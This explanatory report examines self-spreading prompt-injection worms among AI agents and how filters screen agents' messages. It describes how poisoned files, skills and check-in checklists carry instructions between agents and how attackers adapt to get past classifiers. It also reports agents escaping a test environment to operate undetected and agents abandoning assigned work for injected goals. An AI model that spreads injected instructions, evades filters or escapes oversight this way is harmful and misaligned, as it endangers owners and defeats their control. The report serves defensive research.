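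Even a durable message dies out if infected agents meet too few others. If an encounter infects a clean agent with probability *p*, each infected agent must meet more than 1/*p* clean ones, on average, for the number of infections to grow. At the 31% rate that AgentWorm achieved when it messaged Kimi-K2.5 directly, each must meet more than three. The number rises if owners clean some infected agents before those agents can pass the message on.

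### Spread through shared files

An infection can spread between agents that never communicate. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied assistants that each worked for one person, kept a private memory and had no contact with other assistants. Their users exchanged ordinary files, such as reports and handover notes. One assistant read a poisoned file, saved the harmful instructions in its memory and later put them into a new file, which another user's assistant read. Because people unknowingly passed the instructions along in these files, the attack is more like a traditional computer virus than a worm.

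To keep the instructions from fading, the attack had infected assistants send each new file to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions and returned the file. The assistants had to remember the harmful goal and to use the server, but not the exact text of the instructions. This also gave the attacker a copy of everything the infected assistants wrote. However, the attacker had to keep a server running, and an owner could disable this version by blocking unknown outside connections.

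The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and households, each with 3 to 12 assistants running on OpenClaw. Each simulation started with a single poisoned file. The researchers distinguished assistants that remembered the attacker's goal from those that also remembered enough to spread it.

| Model | Assistants with the goal | Assistants able to spread it | Runs that reached a fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|
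| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 76% |

These figures are not comparable with AgentWorm's 63%, which measures a single transmission. The study also counts an assistant as infected if it remembers a harmless goal, such as preferring a brand of cola, although other goals involved repeatedly running an attacker's software.

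Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. To correct for this, *Share-Borne AI Virus* estimated the chance, *p*, that a chain continues after each hop. The chance of reaching hop *h* is *S*(1) × *p*^(*h*−1), where *S*(1) is the chance that the first file infects any agent. For GPT-5.6 Luna, *S*(1) was 0.80 and *p* was 0.71, so the share of chains still spreading halved about every two hops. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *p* was 0.98, so only about 2% of the remaining chains ended at each hop.

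In larger simulations, with 30 assistants, three poisoned files and up to 60 time steps, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 77% of those running each of the other models. The longest chains of infection had eight hops. Assistants infected early passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, enough for an outbreak to grow until no clean assistants are left.

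Assistants varied widely around that average. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Assistants usually adopted the goal once they read a poisoned file, so the spread depended mainly on which assistants read which files. A template that a whole department copies would therefore be far more dangerous than a private note. Wiping one assistant's memory also doesn't end an outbreak while poisoned files remain in circulation, because the assistant may read another the next day.

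The simulations fixed in advance which files each user would share and which assistants would read them. They included no real people who could notice a strange paragraph in a report and delete it. In an office where people read the documents they pass on, the attack would probably spread less.

### From one framework to another

Different agent frameworks store their instructions in different places, which could confine a worm to one framework. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Hermes Agent, a separate framework that also loads files of instructions and installs skills. Hermes scans skills when the owner installs them, and normally loads only a short description until the agent needs the full text. The scanner blocked the original attacks every time. After the researchers adapted the attacks, 57% of 60 trials succeeded with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for skills on OpenClaw.

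In May 2026, Zha and Wang reported a worm that spread between frameworks without being adapted to each. They examined three open-source frameworks, which they didn't name because the developers were still fixing the problems. Their software traced how each framework feeds stored files to the model and found 31 files that an attacker could use. Of these, 26 entered the context as part of a request to the model and 5 as background instructions.

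Models obeyed harmful text more readily when it arrived as part of a request. This makes the checklist for an agent's periodic check-in an attractive target, since the framework presents it to the model as work to do now. An agent could write a stranger's text into the checklist during one conversation and act on it at the next check-in. The attack made three hops without human involvement after the first message, both within each framework and in a chain that crossed between them. In a separate test, an agent with few permissions passed the message to one that could run programs, and the second agent carried out the attacker's commands.

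The evidence for these claims is thin. Zha and Wang report 100% compliance for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but don't say how many trials they ran, and both models were well behind the best available in 2026. They warn that a worm could take over every agent within reach in minutes but give no measured times. OpenClaw agents usually check in every half hour, so three hops could take up to an hour and a half. The study is good evidence that different frameworks share a weakness, but it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed.

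### More capable models

The results for newer models are mixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues put one infected agent in a team of six working on a software project and let it message the others. A mind virus promoting the supremacy of AI spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas spread further. For example, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 took up a campaign for whale welfare and started writing code to translate whale calls instead of doing their assigned work.

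Harmful content thus seems to trigger the resistant models' refusals more than recruitment itself does. An attacker could exploit this with a benign-sounding goal, though a benign goal also does less damage. The most serious actions were rare even among the Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy, and only one trial in 20 escalated to a command that tried to contact the cloud provider's internal server. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses pose "a real but currently limited risk", which seems a fair reading of their results.

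*Share-Borne AI Virus* used an AI agent, with some human guidance, to search for instructions that would spread on each model. The search took 4,002 test runs to succeed on GPT-5.6 Luna, and at an earlier stage the attack had rarely got past the first assistant. The researchers stopped a similar search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about one attack in five was reaching a second hop. They argue that better models make a successful attack more expensive to find but don't rule it out. The GPT-5.6 Luna result supports this, but the Grok search ended too early to be evidence either way. The cost of a search may deter casual attackers, but an attacker who pays for one can use the result on every agent that runs the same model.

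### Worms that attack computers

News reports about "AI worms" may instead refer to worms that use a language model to break into computers, whether or not those computers run agents. Such a worm gets in through weak passwords, unpatched software and similar flaws, and uses the model to work out which flaw to exploit on each machine.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm built at the University of Toronto and partner institutions. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so administrators can stop it by fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. The Toronto worm examines each machine, devises an attack for it, and tries another if the first fails. It runs on an open-weights model small enough for a single graphics processor. When it captures a computer with a suitable processor, it installs a copy of the model,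 and that copy can then direct attacks from weaker machines such as household devices. No AI company can cut the worm off, because it doesn't use any company's service.

The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it found 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The researchers also say it exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities. The worm also read published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training ended.

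The researchers had deliberately given the machines common weaknesses, and they left out features that would hide the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than as evidence that it could go unnoticed. It also notes that familiar measures, such as installing updates, dividing up networks and cancelling stolen passwords, still block the routes the worm uses to spread. A filter on an agent's messages would do nothing against this worm. But a fully updated computer can still host an agent that obeys a hostile message, because AgentWorm and similar attacks don't depend on a flaw in the operating system.

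### Infections outside the laboratory

All these infections took place on test networks or in simulations. Zhang and colleagues, writing in spring 2026, hoped to describe the threat before it could "materialize in the wild".

In September, *Share-Borne AI Virus* argued that self-copying prompt injections were no longer only a research construct. Its main example is OpenAI's report that injections able to copy themselves into emails, files and Slack messages emerged while the company was training its models against attacks. OpenAI saw no effects beyond simulated tool calls, so this too was a laboratory result.

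The other examples in *Share-Borne AI Virus* are real incidents but not infections. One is Riegler and Gautam's count of Moltbook posts with hidden instructions, which measures exposure rather than infection. Another is a serious breach in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and operated undetected for days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* doesn't attribute that breach to a message that copied itself from one agent to the next.

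None of these examples is a self-sustaining infection among agents in ordinary use. That is only weak evidence that no such infection has occurred, because owners have little reason to check an agent that carries an infection but runs no harmful commands.

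## How filters screen an agent's messages

A filter is a check that blocks, marks or sets aside a message before the agent acts on it. Some filters look only at who sent the message, while others need a language model to read all of it. It makes sense to run the filters that use little compute first, so that the language models have less to read. Every filter misses some harmful messages and flags some harmless ones, called false positives.

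### Sender authentication and reputation

A mail server can check an email before any model reads it. Three standards help it tell whether the email comes from the domain in the sender's address. Under SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver can verify. DMARC, which *Agentic AI* (2026) dates to 2012, lets the domain's owner specify what receivers should do with mail that fails these checks.

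The server can also look up the sender's reputation. In *Spam Detection for Inbound Agent Mail*, Muhammad writes that Nylas, a company that hosts mailboxes for agents, looks up the sending server on public blocklists and checks the email's headers for faults that legitimate mail servers don't produce.

These checks take almost no computation, and they catch junk from servers known for spam and email that forges the owner's address. But an attacker who registers a new domain can set up all three standards for it, so a fake invoice sent from that domain can pass them. Messages from a worm like Morris II pass too, because they come from the real accounts of infected assistants. The checks don't apply to forum posts or skills, which have no sending domain.

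### Hidden text

An agent may receive text that a person opening the same document can't see. Web pages can contain comments that browsers don't display, and PDFs can contain white text on a white background. A filter can remove this hidden text before the agent gets the document.

GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on the site for text hidden this way. Their detector needed no language model and processed about 4,300 items per second on a laptop-class machine. It found hidden text in 3.4% of items. Nearly all of it was innocent, such as notes to human editors, and only 43 items contained an attack on somebody else's agent.

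The researchers replayed those 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no model carried out any after the researchers stripped the HTML comments. This was almost guaranteed, since the study only collected attacks in hidden text. The result still supports stripping, which takes little compute and removes a whole class of attack regardless of wording. But stripping would also remove the hidden comments that some projects use to coordinate their own agents, which made up two thirds of the 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI that the study confirmed.

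PDFs and web pages offer many more ways to hide text. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that detects hidden text without knowing which method an attacker used. The tool searches the document for suspicious phrases, takes a picture of the area around each one, and uses character recognition to read the picture. Any words in the file but not in the picture must be hidden. The tool found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that had one, and raised 3 false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference.

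The perfect score is limited evidence of PhantomLint's accuracy, because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases much like those on the tool's own list. The conference's organisers had also reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. Either the authors had removed them before publication or the tool missed them. PhantomLint is also slow, averaging 44 seconds per document on one set and 68 on the other, so an agent that receives 200 attachments a day would need well over two hours of computing time to screen them.

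Skills can also contain hidden text. *When Skills Lie* (2026) points out that an owner who reviews a skill as a formatted page won't see its HTML comments, although the model receives them as instructions. An owner should strip the comments or read the raw file before installing the skill. These steps don't help against harmful text in plain view, such as the "constitution" that Ash adopted.

### Known patterns

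The oldest kind of content filter compares a message with a list of known phrases, links or files. It is fast and works well on copies of known material, such as the identical cryptocurrency commands on Moltbook or a known password stealer inside a skill.

Matching known phrases works much less well on prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo also searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they excluded the output of AI review tools and text by the projects' owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives. In 53 cases the phrase happened to occur in ordinary English, and in 29 someone was quoting an attack to report or discuss it. People discuss attacks far more on GitHub than in most inboxes, so the list would probably raise fewer false alarms on email, though it would still miss attacks that use new wording.

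### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a small model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. It scores each message, and the filter flags any message that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. To compare classifiers fairly, researchers often set each one's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless texts, then measure how many attacks it catches.

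Classifiers are fast enough to check everything an agent reads. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Prompt Guard 2 takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre processor, and that a smaller version takes 19 milliseconds. On Meta's private English test set, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%.

The same classifier did much worse on public test sets. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 classifiers on attacks from three of them. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles tasks such as banking, travel and office work. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted. Six of the classifiers show how much the results varied:

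| Classifier | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
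| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 69.1% |

The three attack columns use the 1% threshold, and the last two use each classifier's default setting. Liu counts a task as blocked if the classifier flags anything harmless that the agent needs to read for it. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of tool outputs but blocked 59.8% of tasks, because a task usually involves several outputs. One of its false positives was a bank's message that a password had been updated.

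Liu attributes the uneven results to classifiers recognising the kind of document they were trained on. PIGuard excels on BIPIA, and its developers trained it on 1,116 BIPIA examples. They also trained it on most of the attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those it hadn't, so having seen the wording didn't help. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text like an agent's tool outputs, did best on both simulated agents.

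Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar problem with classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. On one model, a classifier scored a random attack above a random harmless text 99.6% of the time when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, and 91.2% of the time when they came from datasets not used in training. A developer's own test score is thus a poor guide to how well a classifier will screen messages from other sources.

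A filter's false-positive rate on ordinary sentences is also a poor guide to how often it will flag an agent's harmless messages. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing words that are common in attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the Granite safety model's false-positive rate on this set rose from 1.77% for sentences with one such word to 10.62% for those with three. The team that built NotInject also built PIGuard to reduce this kind of error, but PIGuard still flagged almost a third of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. An owner would learn more by running the filter on a few hundred of the agent's past messages.

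Classifiers are best at catching text that openly gives orders to a model, such as the fake system messages in the Moltbook greetings. They are much worse at catching requests that are harmless in themselves but unrelated to the user's task, such as the one that kept Ash and Flux talking for nine days. PIGuard caught 93% of these requests in BIPIA, but no other method Liu tested caught more than 39%. All of Liu's attacks came from fixed public sets, so an attacker who adapts to the classifier should do better.

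### A second model that reads the message

A general-purpose language model can also act as a filter. It reads the message, often together with the owner's request, and judges whether the message is an attempt to redirect the agent. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had such a model quote the injected text. Software then deleted that text and passed the rest to the agent.

When Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a filter on AgentDojo, it wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool outputs and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. Without a defence, 54.5% of the attackers' goals succeeded with at least one of four attacks, and with this filter none did. The older GPT-3.5 flagged 11.2% of clean outputs and missed 15.7% of contaminated ones. The researchers also found that carelessly worded instructions made the filter ineffective.

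Liu's results for this method were weaker. Two small open models, given the user's request and one tool output at a time, caught 55% to 57% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false positive rate. This is probably partly because the models were small and partly because Liu asked them about actions the user had not requested. One of them caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. A page that quietly biases a recommendation works in much the same way, so the filter would need a question that covers this kind of attack.

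The second model can check what the agent does after receiving a message instead of reading the message itself. Meta's AlignmentCheck compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request and stops the agent if they diverge. In tests on recorded AgentDojo runs, Chennabasappa and colleagues found that it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 2.9% and the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%. With Prompt Guard 2 alone, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 47.0% of tasks. These figures aren't comparable with those of Shi and colleagues, who used a different model and counted success differently.

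The main drawback of a second model is that the owner pays for it to read every message, including the junk. But it has the best chance of catching an attack in unfamiliar words, such as a chat message that asks an agent to add something to its start-up file. If a message contains a link, as with Ash's constitution, checking the message when it arrives is not enough, because the filter would have to read the linked page again each time the agent opened it.

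### Marking outside text as data

The last measure before the agent reads a message is to put boundary markers around the outside text, as OpenClaw does, and tell the model not to obey anything inside. Nylas recommends this for email but warns that it won't stop a determined attacker.

Marking adds only a few tokens and produces no false positives, because it doesn't classify messages. But it stops few attacks by itself. In tests by Shi and colleagues, markers reduced the success rate of attacks from 54.5% to 51.5%. Repeating the user's request reduced it to 29.9%, which is still far too high for an agent that can spend money.

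A more specific instruction may help. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) tested one that lets the agent read and summarise an email's claims about the mailbox, but requires support from a trusted tool or the user's current request before the agent sends, forwards or deletes anything based on them. The instruction is aimed at emails that make a harmful action look like routine work and contain no obvious command for a classifier to find.

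### What to do with a flagged message

Deleting a flagged message is the safest option for the agent, but it is the worst for an honest sender, whose message is lost if the filter flags it by mistake. Deletion makes sense when the owner has already decided to block the sender, but not when a message merely looks suspicious. Nylas, for example, lets owners refuse mail from a listed domain before the mailbox stores it.

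A filter can instead quarantine a message, holding it until a person releases or deletes it. An ordinary junk folder works this way in principle, but Muhammad warns that nobody checks an agent's junk folder from day to day. The owner therefore needs a notice and the reason the filter flagged the message. The agent also must not be able to open the quarantine, or a request to find a missing invoice could lead it to read everything the filter stopped.

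*Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a pipeline that screens medical manuscripts by combining automatic removal with quarantine. It strips invisible characters and white text and logs what it removed. If a document's text layer doesn't match the visible page, a person inspects it, because the mismatch may be a sign of tampering.

The filter can also pass the message on with a warning. This leaves the decision to the model the filter is meant to protect, so it is only reasonable when the agent can do little harm, such as when it only summarises its owner's mail. Removing the suspicious part, as Shi and colleagues did, keeps more of the message useful. With o4-mini as the filter, the agent completed 76% of its tasks under attack without carrying out the attacker's instructions, compared with 64% when it had no defence. But an owner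 would want to know about the cut, since the removed sentence may have been a customer's genuine request.

When a filter withholds a message, telling the agent is better than dropping the message silently. Poehnelt's *Protect Gmail AI Agents with Model Armor* describes a set-up in which Google's Model Armor service checks each email before the agent gets it. If the service detects prompt injection, the agent receives an error instead of the email and can report it to the owner. If the service finds only sensitive data, such as a password, the software masks that part and passes on the rest.

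### When the filter itself fails

A filter can crash, time out or lose its connection to a blocklist. The software can then let messages through unchecked (failing open) or hold them back (failing closed). If an agent can send mail or run programs, its filter should fail closed. Otherwise an attacker could wait for an outage, or cause one by flooding the filter with junk, and then get malicious messages through.

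An email filter can fail closed without losing messages. Muhammad explains that when a temporary fault prevents Nylas from evaluating a blocking rule, it records the reason and returns a code that means the sending server should try again later. No server resends posts and web pages, so the agent's software has to keep its own queue. The owner should also get an alert, because an agent that has stopped receiving mail can look the same as one that hasn't been sent any.

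Partial failures are harder to notice. Many of the classifiers Liu tested accept only 512 tokens and ignore the rest of a longer text unless the software splits it. A message the filter has only partly scanned should count as unchecked.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a filter catches 95% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These rates are generous, since none of Liu's classifiers achieved them on all three test sets. Suppose also that the filter screens 10,000 messages, of which 1.48% are malicious, the share that 10a Labs found on Moltbook. It catches about 141 of the 148 malicious messages and misses 7. It also flags about 99 of the 9,852 harmless ones. Of the 240 messages it flags, 59% are malicious.

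If only 0.1% of the messages are malicious, the same filter catches 9 or 10 of the 10 malicious messages and flags about 100 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are right. The share falls because there are far fewer attacks to find but still many harmless messages to flag by mistake. If *b* is the share of messages that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

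When attacks are rare, this share depends mostly on *f*. In the second example, raising detection from 95% to 100% barely changes the share, while cutting false positives from 1% to 0.1% raises it from 9% to 49%.

Nakibly and Babo found about one attack in every 3.3 million items. At that rate, a filter with 1% false positives would wrongly flag about 33,000 items for each real attack. They used two language models in succession to sort the hidden text, then reviewed by hand everything that didn't come from a project's own templates. Of the 1,019 items the models labelled as attacks, only 32 were real, out of 43 real attacks in total.

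### An agent that must answer its mail

If an agent receives 200 emails a day and 0.1% are malicious, the same filter would wrongly flag about two emails a day, catch a malicious one roughly every five days and miss one about every 100 days. An owner can easily review two or three flagged emails a day, but after weeks of harmless ones, the owner may start releasing them without reading them.

A shop whose agent handles 10,000 messages a day would have about 110 to review, which would take a person nearly two hours at a minute each. Most of these messages would come from ordinary customers, so the shop can't simply delete them or leave them in quarantine for a week. It could let the agent draft a reply to each flagged message in a separate session without tools, and have a person approve the reply before it goes out.

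The shop could raise the threshold to flag fewer messages, but the filter would then miss more attacks. Even at 95% detection, it would miss one malicious message every two days on average. An owner who wants every customer to get an answer therefore has to assume that the agent will sometimes read a malicious message, and limit what the agent can do when that happens.

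## Why filters let some attacks through

Better training would make filters miss fewer attacks, but some would still get through. The wording of a message is often not enough to determine whether it is an attack. Detection also has mathematical limits, and attackers can rewrite their messages or send more of them. These arguments all have some merit, but people often overstate them.

### The same words from different senders

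A request to send last month's invoices to a new accountant is routine if it comes from the agent's owner and attempted theft if it comes from a stranger. A filter that reads only the text has to treat both the same way. If it flags the request, it interrupts the owner's work, and if it doesn't, it lets the thief through.

Antivirus software has a similar problem. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, the computer scientist David Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. The same code could be malware, an ad blocker the owner wanted, or a nuisance the owner knowingly accepted in return for something else.

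The software that receives a message can usually identify the account that sent it, and can give the filter this information and the owner's current request along with the text. The filter should then easily catch a request for invoices from an unknown sender.

Filtering instructions by who wrote them handles many simple cases, but it works less well when the owner has told the agent to follow somebody else's text. If the owner asks the agent to install a program by following the instructions on its website, a stranger's instructions become part of the job. The filter then has to identify which of them the installation needs, and knowing who wrote the page isn't enough to do that.

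The information about the sender can also be wrong or out of date. "Agents of Chaos" (Shapira and colleagues) describes a researcher who emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, from his own address. He claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. But they checked his story by asking the supposedly stolen Discord account, and an impostor would also have answered that he was Andy.

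The researcher then offered other proof, such as a photograph, and the agents rejected that too. Doug objected that the sender was choosing what would count as proof. The objection was reasonable, but the agents would also have refused an owner who really had lost his accounts. A stricter test of ownership keeps out more impostors but also makes it harder for the real owner to get back in.

Two agents with similar information can reach different decisions. Another researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, though both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Mira had given more weight to the researcher's earlier, legitimate questions about research. After comparing notes, the agents agreed to refuse such requests in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files.

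### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no program can separate viruses from all other programs without error. He counted a program as a virus if it modifies other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. His argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector, *D*, exists. Given any program, it correctly answers whether that program is a virus.
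2. An attacker writes a program, *CV*, that runs *D* on *CV* itself.
3. If *D* answers "virus", *CV* does nothing harmful. If *D* answers "not a virus", *CV* infects other programs.
4. If *D* answers "virus", *CV* infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and *D* is wrong.
5. If *D* answers "not a virus", *CV* infects other programs, so it is a virus and *D* is wrong again.

*D* gets *CV* wrong whatever it answers, so a perfect detector can't exist.

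Cohen (1987) showed that this result also applies to detectors that watch what a program does. A virus uses the same system services as other programs, and some legitimate programs behave just like one. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, is a virus by Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does harm depends on its input, so the detector must go back to inspecting that input. Cohen considered limits on sharing more promising.

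The proof assumes that the detector must answer correctly for every possible program. Evans points out that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. For a real computer, one could in theory settle the question by simulating the program through every state the machine can be in. But this is impractical, because a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (not the 81 that Evans gives).

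The proof forces the detector to misjudge *CV*, but wrongly calling *CV* a virus only blocks a program that nobody needs. The detector could flag every program that consults it before acting and inconvenience very few honest programmers. The equivalent for an agent would be a message that tells it to consult the filter and do harm only if the filter approves, and a filter can safely block that too.

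Cohen's proof therefore doesn't explain why most classifiers in Liu's tests caught so few of the attacks hidden in ordinary emails and tables. Cohen claimed less than some people who cite him. He wrote that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus and that a suitable virus can evade any particular detector. He also suggested accepting some false alarms and misses to catch many viruses, which is how filters work today.

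### Messages that a faster filter cannot read

A more recent proof, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), deals directly with language models. It concerns filters that screen a prompt before the model receives it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues were thinking of users who seek dangerous information, but an agent's filter also screens input before it reaches the model.

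Their main result depends on a difference in computing power. A filter normally has to use less of it than the model it protects, so a message could contain something that the model can work out but the filter can't.

Ball and colleagues make this precise with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve, even with many processors. In the best-known version, the setter multiplies two large primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and asks for *r*^(2^*t*) modulo *n*. As far as anyone knows, a solver who has only *n* must do *t* squarings one after another, starting with *r*. The setter can use *p* and *q* to shorten the calculation.

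In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that solving a puzzle unlocks it. The attacker then disguises the puzzle and the encrypted request as the random word choices in an innocent-looking message. A specially built model recovers those choices, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the message from an innocent one.

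The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe. It also requires that the filter be much faster than the model and have no access to its internal workings, and that innocent messages vary enough for attacks to hide among them. Most importantly, the proof shows only that there is some model no such filter can protect. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct is contrived, since it searches its input for hidden puzzles, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

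The warning is fair, but it isn't evidence that current models contain anything similar. An ordinary agent reading a supplier's invoice doesn't look for a puzzle hidden in its wording. The attacks that researchers have got past filters are much simpler and mostly consist of plausible sentences.

Ball and colleagues also prove results about stronger filters, but these require a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. A separate theorem shows that a filter that checks the model's output can fail, even if it has more computing power than the model, when the harm is itself hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of clients. This seems closer to an agent's real problems than the hidden puzzle, because a biased recommendation can look like a good one until somebody acts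 on it.

An owner can narrow the gap in computing power by using a filter as capable as the agent's own model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a trustworthy filter would still use the untrusted model. A good reason, in an agent's case, is that the owner may trust the model well enough in general but not want it to read a stranger's text while it can use tools. The same model can act as the filter in a separate session, with no tools and only one question to answer. It will still make mistakes, but not the ones a small classifier makes because it understands too little.

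### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive attackers, who change a message in response to the defence, are a more practical concern than either proof. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all 12 of the published defences they tested, most of them more than 90% of the time. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The results from Nasr and colleagues are strong evidence that a low miss rate on a fixed set of old attacks is little indication of how well a defence will hold up against a determined opponent. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and chose to test whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need. They also warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because the test conditions differed.

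The AgentWorm experiment is a newer example. The scanner in Hermes Agent, which applies more than 65 rules, blocked Zhang and colleagues' original malicious skills, so the team adapted them. The scanner let every adapted version through. These versions succeeded less often than the originals had on OpenClaw, but not because of the scanner. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's caution and to the way Hermes delays loading a skill's full text.

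Most senders don't adapt their attacks to get past filters. On the open web, Google found mostly amateurs and pranksters, and few signs of advanced methods. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters remain useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. An attacker who sends one crude message to every address on a list can move on to the next victim when a filter blocks it.

Filters protect less well when many owners use the same one, because an attacker who finds a message that passes a popular classifier can send it to everyone who uses it. Cohen saw the same danger for antivirus software and suggested that defenders use a variety of detectors, so that no single virus could beat them all. Using different filters makes a successful message less reusable, but it doesn't protect an owner whom an attacker has singled out. Nasr and colleagues report that combining several filters didn't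 stop their attacks.

Owners can at least avoid helping attackers adapt. Cohen noted that an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can keep a virus just below it. An agent that tells a stranger why the filter held a message reveals much the same information. The agent should explain the decision only to its owner and send the stranger at most a neutral acknowledgement.

### Repeated attempts

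An attacker who can't improve a message may still succeed by trying again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, this chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. OpenClaw's developers cite a public contest in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had a 0.5% success rate. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 39%.

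Repeated attempts to get past a filter are often not independent. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so if it blocks one copy of a message, it will usually block the rest. A language model usually writes with some randomness, so an agent may refuse a request once and accept the same request later. Repeating a message therefore works better against the agent than against a simple filter in front of it.

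The AgentWorm results allow a rough check of the formula, because Zhang and colleagues recorded how often the worm succeeded on its first attempt and within three attempts. The last column shows the formula's prediction for three independent attempts.

| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts | Prediction for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% |
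| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% |

All five models did better than the formula predicts. GLM-5 stands out, since two more attempts added only 8 percentage points.

Averaging probably explains part of the shortfall. Each row combines three routes of infection and three harmful tasks, some of which worked far better than others. If half of the combinations always succeeded and half never did, the success rate would be 50% after one attempt and still 50% after three, because the combinations that failed once would fail every time. GLM-5 comes fairly close to this pattern, as it usually accepted the malicious skill and usually resisted the other routes.

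The design of the experiment also lowered the number. The infected agent tried again only if the harmful text had not reached the other agent's start-up file. If the text got there but the other agent later refused to carry it out, the trial counted as a failure without another attempt. The table is therefore good evidence against simply applying the formula, but it doesn't show how much more likely a model is to resist a second attempt than a first.

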